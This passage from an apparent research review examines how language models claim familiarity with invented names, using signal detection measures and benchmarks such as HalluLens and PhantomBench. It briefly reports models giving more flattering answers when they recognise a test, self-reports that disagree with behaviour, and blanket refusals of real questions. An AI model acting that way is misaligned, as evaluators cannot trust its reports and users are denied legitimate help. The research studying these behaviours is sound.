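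The third possibility is that GPT-3.5 recognised what sort of test it was taking. In 2024 Salecha and colleagues found that models give more socially desirable answers when they can tell they are filling in a personality questionnaire. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, the researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 questions. Larger batches, which make the purpose of the questions more obvious, produced more flattering answers. Speed's method offered many similar clues, since GPT-3.5 received instructions and then one item after another.

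Recognizing the test could raise or lower a model's familiarity ratings, and it is hard to say which. If a model simply gives whatever answers look best, it should claim to know more, as the students did when Paulhus and colleagues asked them to impress. But if it has learned that such lists contain fakes, cautious answers look better. Either effect would shift the threshold for claiming familiarity. Caution alone could explain why GPT-3.5 claimed to know none of the foils, but not why it claimed to know all the real items, if it did, so the missing hit rate matters here too.

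A study could reduce these clues by presenting each item in a separate conversation, as *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) does with a questionnaire about personality and feelings. Its neutral prompt still gives a clue, because it begins by telling the model that it is completing a psychometric questionnaire. More usefully, the study's latest round tested 82 base models and 101 models with further training, once with the neutral prompt and once with an instruction to simulate a human. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how much that instruction changes them. Speed could not make this comparison because GPT-3.5 took the Over-Claiming Questionnaire only while simulating a human.

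Speed was probably right that this particular list would not reveal hallucination in GPT-3.5, but familiarity ratings in general still might. The perfect score is also consistent with the model's habit of inventing facts, which Speed's paper also mentions. A rating scale includes "never heard of it" as an ordinary answer, whereas a request to summarise an invented paper presupposes that the paper exists.

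Familiarity ratings also call for caution because what models report about themselves often disagrees with what they do. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models described themselves as altruistic 77.5% of the time on average but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between models' direct predictions of their own behaviour and how they behaved. Asking them about AI assistants in general worked somewhat better (0.16). These results concern conduct rather than knowledge, so familiarity ratings may still be useful, but researchers have to check them against other evidence.

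### Two hundred invented bacteria

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) wanted to use language models to fill gaps in databases of bacterial traits, such as whether a species forms spores. They asked the models to rate their own familiarity so that they could discard answers about species unfamiliar to the model.

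Bacterial names make good foils because their Latin form is so regular that an invented name can easily look right. Each name has two parts, a genus followed by a word for the species. The researchers invented 200 names, in four sets of 50, and checked that no recognised database contained them.

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | *Amber Field* |
| Two invented Latin words | *Solispira lumina* |
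| Real genus, invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus, real species word | *Temporibacter coli* |

The study's website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, presents these sets as increasingly realistic. A model can reject "Amber Field" without knowing anything about bacteria. "Mycobacterium ferrum" is harder to reject, because a model that knows the genus can say something plausible about any supposed member. An average over all 200 names therefore mixes very easy foils with fairly hard ones. A model that rejected every pair of English words but claimed to know half of the other names would have an overall false-alarm rate of only 37.5%.

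The researchers asked the models to rate their familiarity with each name as "limited", "moderate" or "extensive", using three prompt templates. Template 1 defines each level in one line and offers no other answer. Template 2 has longer definitions and an instruction to answer "NA" if the name is not real or there is no information about it. Template 3 also allows "NA" but defines the levels by numbers. For example, "limited" means fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome, and "extensive" means more than fifty articles. It also gives real species as examples of each level.

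These questions differ from the human questionnaire. In the main templates, as worded in MicrobeLLM, their testing software, the researchers ask how much research exists on a species, not how well the model knows it. This hardly matters for a foil, since any level above "NA" implies that the species exists and that somebody has studied it. The difference matters more for a real species, because a model could recognise the name, have no other information about the species and still guess correctly that the literature is small.

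MicrobeLLM's newer templates are closer to a true familiarity question. Each covers a single trait, such as whether a species needs oxygen, and asks for "your level of scientific knowledge" about it. Each also instructs the model to answer "NA" if its knowledge of the trait is only an assumption from the wider group. This addresses the problem with "Mycobacterium ferrum", where a general fact about the genus might be mistaken for knowledge of the species.

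### How often the models claimed a foil

All 57 models rated the 200 names with template 3. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the newest, such as GPT-5, are no longer the strongest available. Overall, they gave an invented name a level 33.6% of the time and answered "NA" 66% of the time. The remaining 0.3% of requests produced no usable answer.

The models varied widely around the average. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, claimed familiarity with 1 of the 200 names (0.5%), GPT-5 with 5, and Grok 4 with 8. Llama-3.2-3B-instruct, a small open model, correctly answered "NA" to only 8% of the names. The order of the best models means little, because the difference of four names between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 could easily be chance.

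Many of these false claims were ratings of "limited" knowledge. On their website, Münch and colleagues also report results when only "moderate" and "extensive" count as claims. By this stricter count, the best models claimed that between 0% and 0.5% of the invented species had at least a moderate body of research behind them, while the worst claimed this for about 65%.

The wording of the template can matter a lot, at least for one weak model. Llama-3-8B-instruct misclassified 98% of the foils with template 1, 97.5% with template 2 and 74% with template 3. Allowing the model to answer "NA" and warning it that a name might not be real made almost no difference. Only template 3, which included numbers and examples, helped. Perhaps the model could more easily recognize that an invented species had no articles or genomes than that its name was fake, but the templates differ in too many ways to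 be sure.

Münch and colleagues report error rates of 1.5%, 0.5% and 0% on the same three templates for larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first figure is surprising because template 1 allows only the three levels, all of which are wrong for an invented species, so a model that followed the instructions would misclassify every name. These models must have refused or given an answer outside the list nearly every time. Template 1 therefore partly measures whether a model will break the required format to avoid a false claim, which is different from how readily it makes such claims when the instructions allow it not to.

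### The 0–3 score

The website also gives each model an average score for its answers to the foils. An "NA" or a refusal scores 3, "limited" scores 2, "moderate" scores 1 and "extensive" scores 0. The average ranges from 0, for a model that always claims extensive knowledge, to 3, for one that never claims any.

The score improves on a plain false-alarm rate by counting a claim that a fake species is thoroughly studied as worse than a claim that it is obscure. But the points are arbitrary, and very different models can get the same score. A model that rates every foil "limited" scores 2.0 with a false-alarm rate of 100%. A model that answers "NA" to two thirds of the foils and "extensive" to the rest also scores 2.0, but its false-alarm rate is 33%.

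The overall ranking averages the score across all three templates, so it can favor models that ignore instructions. A model that obeys template 1 can score at most 2 on it, which limits its overall score to 2.67 even if it rejects every foil on the other two templates, while a model that ignores that template's instructions can reach 3.

The score's most important omission is real names. It uses only invented ones, so a model that answers "NA" to every name, including *Escherichia coli*, would get the maximum.

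### Ratings of real species

Münch and colleagues did collect ratings of real species, but analysed them separately. They used template 3 to ask 22 models about 3,884 well-documented bacteria. The models often disagreed. They all chose the same category for only 91 species, and for 456 species their answers covered all four categories, including "NA". Some disagreements seem to come from the species' names. For instance, taxonomists had recently moved *Metamycoplasma arthritidis* to a new genus, so most of the literature on it probably uses another name.

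Nobody knows how much each model really knows about each species, so the researchers used the number of Google results for the species' exact name as a proxy. *Escherichia coli* had the most results, at 118 million, while *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* had 4. For each model, they calculated the rank correlation between its ratings and these counts, which would be 1 if the ratings and counts put the species in the same order. The correlation was 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.36 for GPT-4o-mini.

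GPT-4o-mini rated 1,391 species "extensive", while GPT-4 rated only 111 that highly. Münch and colleagues suggest that smaller models may overestimate their familiarity or may use different internal thresholds. Signal detection theory was designed to separate such explanations, but the correlation cannot. The correlation also leaves out every "NA" answer, so a model could wrongly label several hundred famous bacteria as nonexistent without lowering its correlation, as long as it ranked the others sensibly.

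GPT-5-nano, which had the lowest false-alarm rate, and GPT-4 answered "NA" to about twice as many real species as the other models did. The researchers attribute part of the two models' high correlations to caution. Caution would also reduce false claims about invented names, so GPT-5-nano may rank first partly because of a strict threshold rather than an exceptional ability to recognise fakes.

The ratings do partly reflect what the models know. In a separate test, the models had to choose an answer for each of ten traits of the real species, with no option to abstain. Their average accuracy, adjusted for how common each answer was, was 72.6% for species they had rated "limited", 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive". The increase is small and varies by trait. In the best pairing of model and trait, counting only species rated "extensive" raised accuracy on Gram staining, a standard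 way to classify bacteria, from 69.5% to 98.1%, but accuracy on tolerance of extreme environments fell by 7 points.

Well-studied species may be more typical of their group, which would make their traits easier to guess. Even so, the ratings predict some of the models' behavior elsewhere, unlike most of the self-descriptions in *Strangers to Themselves*. One reason may be that the templates are about the state of research rather than the model.

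### From graded ratings to d′ and c

The study has everything a signal detection analysis needs, including real items, invented items and a graded scale. UBC's *The Over-Claiming Technique (OCT)* explains that a graded scale makes it possible to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each possible cutoff.

Suppose that a model rates 200 real species and 200 invented ones as follows. The numbers are made up.

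| Rating | Real species | Invented species |
|---|---|---|
| NA | 20 | 120 |
| Limited | 50 | 56 |
| Moderate | 70 | 20 |
| Extensive | 60 | 4 |

The four ratings allow three cutoffs, which work as they do in the human questionnaire. The next table lists them from most lenient to strictest.

| What counts as a claim | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited or higher | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
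| Moderate or higher | 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| Extensive only | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.53 | 1.29 |

The ROC curve joins these three points to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the model could not distinguish real species from invented ones, the points would lie on the diagonal between the corners. The further they rise above it, the better the model distinguishes the two. The area under the curve is about 0.84, compared with 0.5 for the diagonal. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen real species has a higher rating than a randomly chosen invented one, with a tie counting as half. Unlike d′, the area doesn't require the two familiarity curves to be normal.

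In this example, d′ is nearly the same at every cutoff, which suggests that the two familiarity curves are about equally wide. With actual bacteria, d′ would probably rise as the cutoff became stricter, because some real species are famous and others almost unknown, which widens the curve for real species. Averaging across the cutoffs, as Paulhus and colleagues did for people, gives a d′ of 1.54 and a c of 0.39.

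The model's score on the 0–3 scale would be 2.46. A second model that gave real species the same mix of ratings as invented ones would also score 2.46, although its d′ would be 0.

The scale combines whether a species exists with how much research there is on it, so a model that correctly rates a real but obscure species "limited" is marked as missing it at the second and third cutoffs. The most lenient cutoff is therefore the fairest test of whether a model recognises real names. The stricter cutoffs are better for showing how far a model exaggerates when it makes a false claim.

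In the published result, GPT-5-nano claimed familiarity with 1 of the 200 foils, a false-alarm rate of 0.005. Its d′ and c also depend heavily on the missing hit rate, the share of real species to which it gave a level. At the lenient cutoff, a hit rate of 80% would give a d′ of 3.42 and a c of 0.87, while a hit rate of 40% would give a d′ of 2.32 and a c of 1.41. Münch and colleagues have published their full database of answers, so anyone could calculate these scores for the models that rated both lists without querying them again.

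## Benchmarks of invented names: HalluLens and PhantomBench

Most tests that use invented names ask the model something like "What can you tell me about X?" rather than "Do you know X?" People usually ask chatbots for information in the same way, and rarely ask them to rate their familiarity with a plant or a medical term. A model that describes X has claimed familiarity. It has abstained if it says it has no record of X, doubts that X exists or asks what the user means.

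This avoids relying on what a model reports about itself, but it makes scoring harder. Each answer must be classified as a claim or an abstention, usually by another language model because there are often tens of thousands of answers. Also, when X is real, a refusal no longer shows that the model has never heard of X, because it may know X well but not the fact in question.

The method dates from *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which put invented and real concepts into the same templates, such as "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" and "What is the capital city of France?". The paper pooled the results with those from two other sets of questions, one of which used false premises about real things. GPT-4 refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions in the pool and 12.1% of the answerable ones, which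 gives a d′ of 1.56 and a c of −0.39 if every non-refusal counts as a claim. *HypoTermQA* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2024) used questions that each combined one of 784 invented terms, such as "Turbo-jump dribble", with a similar real one. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B gave a valid answer less than 6% of the time.

### How HalluLens makes its foils

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use two sets of foils in *HalluLens*. To make one set, MixedEntities, they swap words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produces names like "Penapis lusitanica". The species names come from a database of more than 145,000 taxonomic records, and the medicines from a list of about 250,000. The set contains 8,000 foils, 2,000 of each kind. A new name becomes a foil if it does not appear in the source list. This check is quick but not conclusive, since biologists have described far more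 species than the database contains, and a few of the foils may be real.

The other set, GeneratedEntities, has 1,950 names of businesses, events and product brands invented by language models. A prompt might ask for a familiar-sounding name, not yet in use, for a new bookstore in Hong Kong, and one result was "Storyhouse". Bang and colleagues search the web for each name and keep only those that return no results.

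Language models often recognise names they made up, which would give them an unfair advantage on a test built from those names. Bang and colleagues therefore use three models from different companies: two generate names and the third combines them. When they used a single model to generate all the names, the scores depended on which model they chose.

Bang and colleagues put each foil into one of ten phrasings, such as "I'm curious about the plant known as X. What can you tell me?". Llama-3.1-70B, which is also one of the models they tested, then judges whether the answer treats the thing as real. On a sample of 440 answers, it agreed with human judges 94.8% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate a model that accepts 20% of the foils as real from one that accepts 60%, but not to rank models that differ by two or three points.

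Some answers would be difficult for any judge. A Claude model described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then said this was about all it could confidently provide. The claim is false, but more hesitant than a long, invented description would be. Another model, asked about "Trixide-H Tablet", offered general information about the tablet and advised the user to consult a doctor. The judge's instructions also count this as a claim, though the answer contains no facts about the tablet.

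### False alarms and refusals in HalluLens

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all released in 2024. Their "false acceptance rate", the share of foils that a model accepts, is the same as the false-alarm rate. They also gave the models 5,000 short factual questions written from Wikipedia pages, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". Because the models had presumably trained on Wikipedia, the researchers count every refusal to answer these questions as a mistake. The next table shows both results, with the models ordered by their average false-alarm rate on the two sets.

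| Model | False alarms, mixed names | False alarms, generated names | Refusals of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.1% | 11.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1% | 10.4% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.7% | 21.5% | 22.9% |
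| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 61.0% | 20.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 34.2% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 90.9% | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models made more false claims about the mixed names than about the generated ones. Latin species names are probably the main reason, as they were for the invented bacteria in the familiarity ratings. GPT-4o accepted as real 91% of the invented bacteria, 82% of the plants and 68% of the animals, but only 22% of the medicines.

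The two Gemma models accepted none of the invented medicines because they refuse to give information about any medicine, real or invented. Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate averaged 78% on the other three kinds of name, so its 58.7% in the table would be much higher without these refusals.

Bang and colleagues grouped the cities and countries in the generated names by how often books mention them, and the false-alarm rate was highest for the middle group. They suggest that a model can detect that it has little information about an obscure place, and has enough about a famous one to detect that a business or event is missing. For a place in between, it would have enough information to write something plausible but not enough to reject the name.

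Models with fewer false alarms also tended to refuse more real questions (last column of the table). The three models with the fewest false alarms, all from the Llama 3.1 family, each refused more than half of the real questions. GPT-4o, which refused only 4%, is in the lower half of the table. The rank correlation between how often models refuse real questions and how rarely they accept invented names is 0.82, so most of the differences in false alarms could come from general caution. There are exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-14B, which had fewer false alarms on average than either Claude 3 model but refused far fewer real questions.

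Counting every attempt at a real question as a hit gives rough values for d′ and c. The next table lists these values for four models, calculated using the false-alarm rates for the generated names.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
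| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.19 | 2.62 | −0.42 |

GPT-4o accepted almost three times as many foils as Llama-3.1-8B, but by this measure it was much better at telling real names from invented ones. Llama-3.1-8B accepted so few foils mainly because it seldom answered anything.

Llama-3.3-70B is a later version of Llama-3.1-70B and is the same size. It was readier to answer than the earlier version and also somewhat more discriminating. On the generated names, the false-alarm rate doubled, c fell by 0.65 and d′ rose by 0.49. On the mixed names, the false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 67%, c fell by 0.78 and d′ rose by 0.22. Someone who tested only foils would see the higher false-alarm rates but not the better discrimination, and would conclude that the update had made the model worse.

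These values are rough, because the questions about real and invented names were of different kinds. "What can you tell me about X?" can be answered with almost anything about X, whereas a Wikipedia question needs one particular fact. A model may have learned about an album but not who played the flute on it, so the hit rate of a cautious model comes out too low. With the mixed names, Llama-3.1-8B gets a d′ of −0.11, which would mean that invented species are slightly more familiar to it than real things. The hits also include wrong answers, which made up 45% of GPT-4o's attempts and 48% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A fair calculation would need answers to the same open question about real plants, medicines and bookstores.

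*KGHaluBench* (2026), which uses no foils, supports the point about caution. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of its entities correctly, so their knowledge of these entities seems about equal. Llama gave a false description in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, which leaves abstention rates of about 31% for Llama and less than 3% for Gemma.

### How PhantomBench makes its foils

Jung and Gonen built a much larger set of foils, also by recombining real names. They treat general terms differently from names of particular things.

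The method for inventing terms cuts words from real terms into parts, keeping common beginnings and endings whole, and joins parts of different words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half of the words in a real term with made-up or borrowed ones, so that "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". Many of the resulting terms contain only real words in a new combination, such as "levamisole dermatitis".

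The invented names of entities (events, places and creative works) combine a phrase that recurs in many real names, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in", with rarer words from other names. Two examples are "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human", the second of which is supposed to be a conference.

Recombination often produces something real by accident, so Jung and Gonen searched for each candidate in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four capitalization patterns. They rejected any name that occurred even once. Of 109,573 candidates, 28% turned out to exist. After removing some of the most repetitive entities, they kept 62,411 foils, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. Nearly half of the foils are medical terms.

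A name missing from Dolma may still exist, or exist in a slightly different form. To estimate how much this matters, Jung and Gonen had a model with web search look for 2,260 of the foils, and it flagged 4.6% as real. In a separate check, 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma, such as "vibration coefficients" for the foil "vibratory coefficients". Leaving out either group changed the false-alarm rates by less than half a percentage point on average. They also tested OLMo-7B, which was trained on the same version of Dolma, so searching Dolma shows directly whether a name was in the model's main training data.

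Whether the foils look real is harder to establish. Two people rated a sample of them alongside rare genuine names. They found the invented names about as plausible as the genuine ones, but the comparison included only 10 genuine terms and 12 genuine entities, too few to rule out a moderate difference. They rated the invented entities as clearly less specific, at 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for the genuine entities. The invented name "Delta Air train crash", for example, could easily be a loose description of something that happened, which is usually not true of an actual event's title.

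Models made more false claims about more plausible foils, as signal detection theory predicts. False claims were more common for names to which a language model assigned a higher probability (a correlation of 0.19) and for names that more closely resembled the real ones they came from (0.21). Both correlations are weak, so most of the variation between foils has some other cause.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each answer abstains. On 120 answers, it agreed with four human judges about as well as they agreed with one another. Its instructions define abstention fairly broadly, counting any answer that expresses enough uncertainty, points out a problem with the question, or suggests a similar real term and describes that instead. Jung and Gonen call the share of all other answers the hallucination rate, which is therefore a false-alarm rate.

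### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, including six widely used open models that they tested on every foil. For each name, they asked whether it existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. The table gives the false-alarm rates, averaged over the 17 sources of names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
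|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

All six models made more false claims when asked what a name meant than when asked whether it existed. The gap can be much wider in newer and stronger models. On a sample of about 1,000 terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash said that 6.3% existed but explained 41.6%. It must therefore have explained many terms that it would have rejected if asked directly whether they existed.

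Presupposition alone cannot explain why the models made more false claims when asked questions like "What does X mean?" than when asked questions like "When was X first introduced?" Both kinds of question presuppose that X exists, yet all six models made fewer false claims in reply to the second. Llama 3.1 8B made far fewer in reply to the second kind than when asked outright whether X existed.

Jung and Gonen suggest that the models are also sensitive to how open-ended a question is. Asking for a date or place requires a more specific answer than asking for a meaning. In a further test with terms, false-alarm rates were higher for other open-ended questions, about a name's origin, its uses and its relation to other concepts, than for questions about dates and places.

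The way the foils are made may also affect the results. Levamisole is a real drug, so someone who had never seen the phrase "levamisole dermatitis" could still infer that it would mean skin inflammation caused by levamisole. A model that gives this explanation without a caveat has made a false claim under the scoring rules, but it has done little more than interpret the phrase. A stricter test of false familiarity would separate such answers from those that add invented details, such as symptoms, a date of discovery or the name of a discoverer.

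The gap sometimes disappears for entities. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 2.8% of the invented terms and explained 35.0% of them, but it accepted 29.3% of the invented entities and explained 28.6%. One possible reason is that the invented entities are vague. A model asked whether a loosely named election or festival took place may match it to a similar real one and answer yes.

In signal detection terms, the simplest reading is that the wording moves the threshold. If a model's sensitivity stayed the same, a rise from 16.2% to 33.4% would mean that the threshold fell by 0.56 standard deviations, and the rise for Gemini 3.6 Flash would mean that it fell by 1.32. But "Is X a real term?" also introduces a bias, because people tend to ask it when they suspect that the answer is no. A model that has learned this pattern will reject more foils and also more real terms. Hit rates under both wordings are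 needed to tell whether asking directly makes a model better at distinguishing real terms from foils or only more likely to reject both.

In practice, the difference between wordings matters more than its cause. A developer who tests a model only by asking whether terms exist will underestimate how often it misleads users, who mostly ask what things mean. The wording can also change which model does better. Llama 3.1 8B does worse than Qwen 2.5 7B when asked about existence, but better when asked about dates and places.

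All these figures are for models answering from memory. Jung and Gonen note that the chat versions of commercial models now often search the web first, and are more likely to abstain when the search finds nothing. They expect this to work less well for rare terms, for languages other than English, and in hospitals or other settings where privacy rules out a search.

### Size, reasoning and specialisation

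Jung and Gonen found that larger models in the Qwen 3 family recognised foils better only up to a point. Averaged over the four questions, the false-alarm rate for entities fell from 27% for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to 10% for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose back to 27% for the largest (32 billion). The rates for terms were lower but followed the same pattern.

They also report that the rate for entities rose from 5% in Llama's 8-billion-parameter model to 21% in its 70-billion-parameter one. This is weaker evidence about size, because the smaller model is version 3.1 and the larger is version 3.3. Bang and colleagues tested both versions at 70 billion parameters and found average false-alarm rates of 24% for version 3.1 and 41% for version 3.3, so the change of version could account for much of the rise from 5% to 21%. Their results within version 3.1 show no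 clear trend with size either, with rates of 13% at 8 billion parameters, 24% at 70 billion and 7% at 405 billion.

These results are less paradoxical if a false-alarm rate depends on both a model's sensitivity and its threshold for answering. Extra knowledge may help a model distinguish foils from real names, but developers also tend to make larger models more willing to answer. In HalluLens, the larger Llama 3.1 models refused fewer of the real questions than the 8-billion-parameter model did.

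The models trained to reason at length before answering did well when asked whether a term existed but badly on the other questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, accepted only 4% of the terms as real but explained the meaning of 55% and gave a place of origin for 73%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B accepted 9% and explained 67%. The six core models explained 36% of the same terms on average. Jung and Gonen conclude, in line with earlier work, that reasoning models are more prone to claiming familiarity with invented terms. These models come from different companies and differ in size and training, so their reasoning is only one possible cause. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning would be more convincing.

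The closest result to that comparison suggests the opposite. When GPT-OSS-20B went from its low to its medium setting, the share of terms it explained fell from 55% to 41%. However, the model often ran out of space before reaching an answer, and Jung and Gonen counted only the answers it finished. At the medium setting, it finished 80% of the questions about meaning. Even if every unfinished answer had been a false claim, the rate would have been about 53%, still slightly below the low setting's. It finished only a quarter of the questions about place, so the apparent improvement there, from 73% to 44%, could easily be due to which answers it finished. At the high setting, it finished so few that Jung and Gonen left the results out.

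Specialist training had no consistent effect either. The table compares three specialised models with the general models they came from. The invented terms are from each specialised model's field, and the results are averages over the four questions.

| Field | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
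| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

MedGemma had roughly half as many false alarms as the general model, while the other two had more. Studying a field could make invented terms easier to spot, but it also makes all of the field's terminology look more familiar. Training on confident medical or legal answers could also teach a model to answer confidently more often. In people, expertise modestly reduced overclaiming, while feeling like an expert increased it. Something similar may be happening here, but a false-alarm rate alone cannot show it, and the same models would also need to be tested on real medical and legal terms.

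### False statements inside an abstention

A model that declines to describe a foil may still say something false about a related subject. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific factual claims about related subjects. They checked these claims against the web and found something false or invented in 11 answers, or 17% of the 64. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

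Their "Delta Air train crash" example shows how this happens. Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be any well-documented event of that name, then mentioned a Delta plane supposedly grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. A user asking about a crash might well take this to be the event they had in mind.

The false-alarm rate leaves out such statements, which is appropriate if the aim is to measure claims to know the foil. Measuring how often answers mislead users requires a second metric. Suppose a model claims to know 10% of the foils and abstains on the other 90%, and 17% of its abstentions contain something false. About 25% of its answers would then be misleading, and most of those would count as abstentions. This assumes that the 17% share from the small mixed sample applies to this model, an assumption Jung and Gonen did not test.

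### Caution about real concepts

Jung and Gonen also asked eight of the models about real concepts, both common ones that appear at least 500 times in Dolma and rare ones that appear no more than 15 times. They drew these from the same sources as the foils and used them in the same kinds of question, which makes the comparison closer than the one in HalluLens.

Most models abstained much more on foils than on common concepts, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But the three that abstained most on foils, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common concepts, so general caution may partly explain their strong results. Jung and Gonen plot the rates for common concepts without printing the numbers, so readers can't calculate exact values of d′ and c from the paper.

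Even with the numbers, the calculation would need care, because abstentions on real concepts often differ from abstentions on foils. For example, a model asked where a common concept was discovered may reply that it has no particular place of discovery. Jung and Gonen's categories include this kind of answer, which declines the question but treats the concept as real. It was more frequent for common concepts than for foils. A signal detection table would count it as a miss, although it shows familiarity with the concept. The answers to "Does X exist?" would give a cleaner hit rate.

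### Foils as a stand-in for rare concepts

Testing models on rare concepts is hard because checking an answer about, say, an obscure disease takes an expert and a lot of time. Answers about foils are easier to check, since any description of a foil is false. Jung and Gonen therefore asked whether models respond to foils and rare concepts in the same way. If so, researchers could use foils to predict how models respond to rare concepts.

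Jung and Gonen calculated the abstention rate in 64 settings, one for each combination of eight models, four questions and two kinds of name. The rates for foils correlated at 0.755 with those for rare concepts and at 0.322 with those for common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on foils and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into types, such as admitting ignorance, asking for context or suggesting a misspelling, and compared how often each type occurred. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between Qwen 2.5 7B's distributions of types was 0.04 for foils and rare concepts, and 0.42 for foils and common ones. Foils were closer to rare concepts than to common ones for all eight models. However, sorting the answers was difficult, and the judge and the human annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

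This is good evidence that a model and question with a high abstention rate on foils will usually have a high rate on rare concepts too. It is weaker evidence than 64 independent results would be, because each model appears eight times, and a few models that abstain very often or very rarely could produce much of the correlation. The lower figure for common concepts may be partly a statistical effect. If most models abstain on few of these concepts, the rates differ little between settings, which can lower the correlation.

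Abstention rates can also be highly correlated without being equal. If every model abstained 20 percentage points less often on rare concepts than on foils in every setting, the correlation would be 1, but all the models would be distinguishing obscure real things from invented ones, with a d′ above 0.

The false-alarm rate for foils also cannot be used to estimate the error rate for rare concepts, because a model's description of a foil is always false, while its description of a rare disease may be right. Two models that describe 40% of the foils and 40% of the rare diseases would look the same in this comparison, even if one had learned the diseases from a medical textbook and the other was guessing. Foils can predict how willing a model is to answer when it has little information, but someone still has to check those answers to find out how often they are wrong.

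## References, papers and books: tests with actual sources

People ask chatbots for references, summaries of papers and opinions on books they are reading. A model can falsely claim familiarity with a source in four situations, only one of which requires a source that does not exist.

| Situation | Example of a false claim | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| No such work | A summary of an article that nobody wrote | A search for the title |
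| A real work that the model has not learned | An opinion on a passage in an obscure biography | The text of the book, since a search only confirms that the book exists |
| A known work with an invented part | An account of a scene that is not in a famous film | Good knowledge of the film |
| A document not supplied | A reading of an X-ray that the user forgot to attach | The conversation itself |

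These situations need separate tests because a model can do well in one and badly in another. Web search, for example, protects well against invented titles but can't supply the text of a book that isn't online.

### Asking who wrote an invented paper

The closest study to a familiarity test with real and invented papers is an early one that used references the models generated themselves. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models to list five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, for 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

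GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. Three Llama 2 models invented between 66.2% and 76.7%. Many of the invented titles combined parts of real ones, as PhantomBench's foils do. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" differs from a real title mainly in replacing "Grid" with "Cloud".

The researchers then questioned each model in new sessions about the titles it had produced. They asked directly whether the reference existed, using three versions of the question. One version asked this outright, and the other two mentioned that a language model or an assistant had produced the reference. They put each version to the model ten times and recorded the share of "yes" answers. They also asked indirectly, by asking who wrote the work. They did this three times in separate sessions and had the same model estimate how much the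 lists of authors overlapped, from 0 to 100%.

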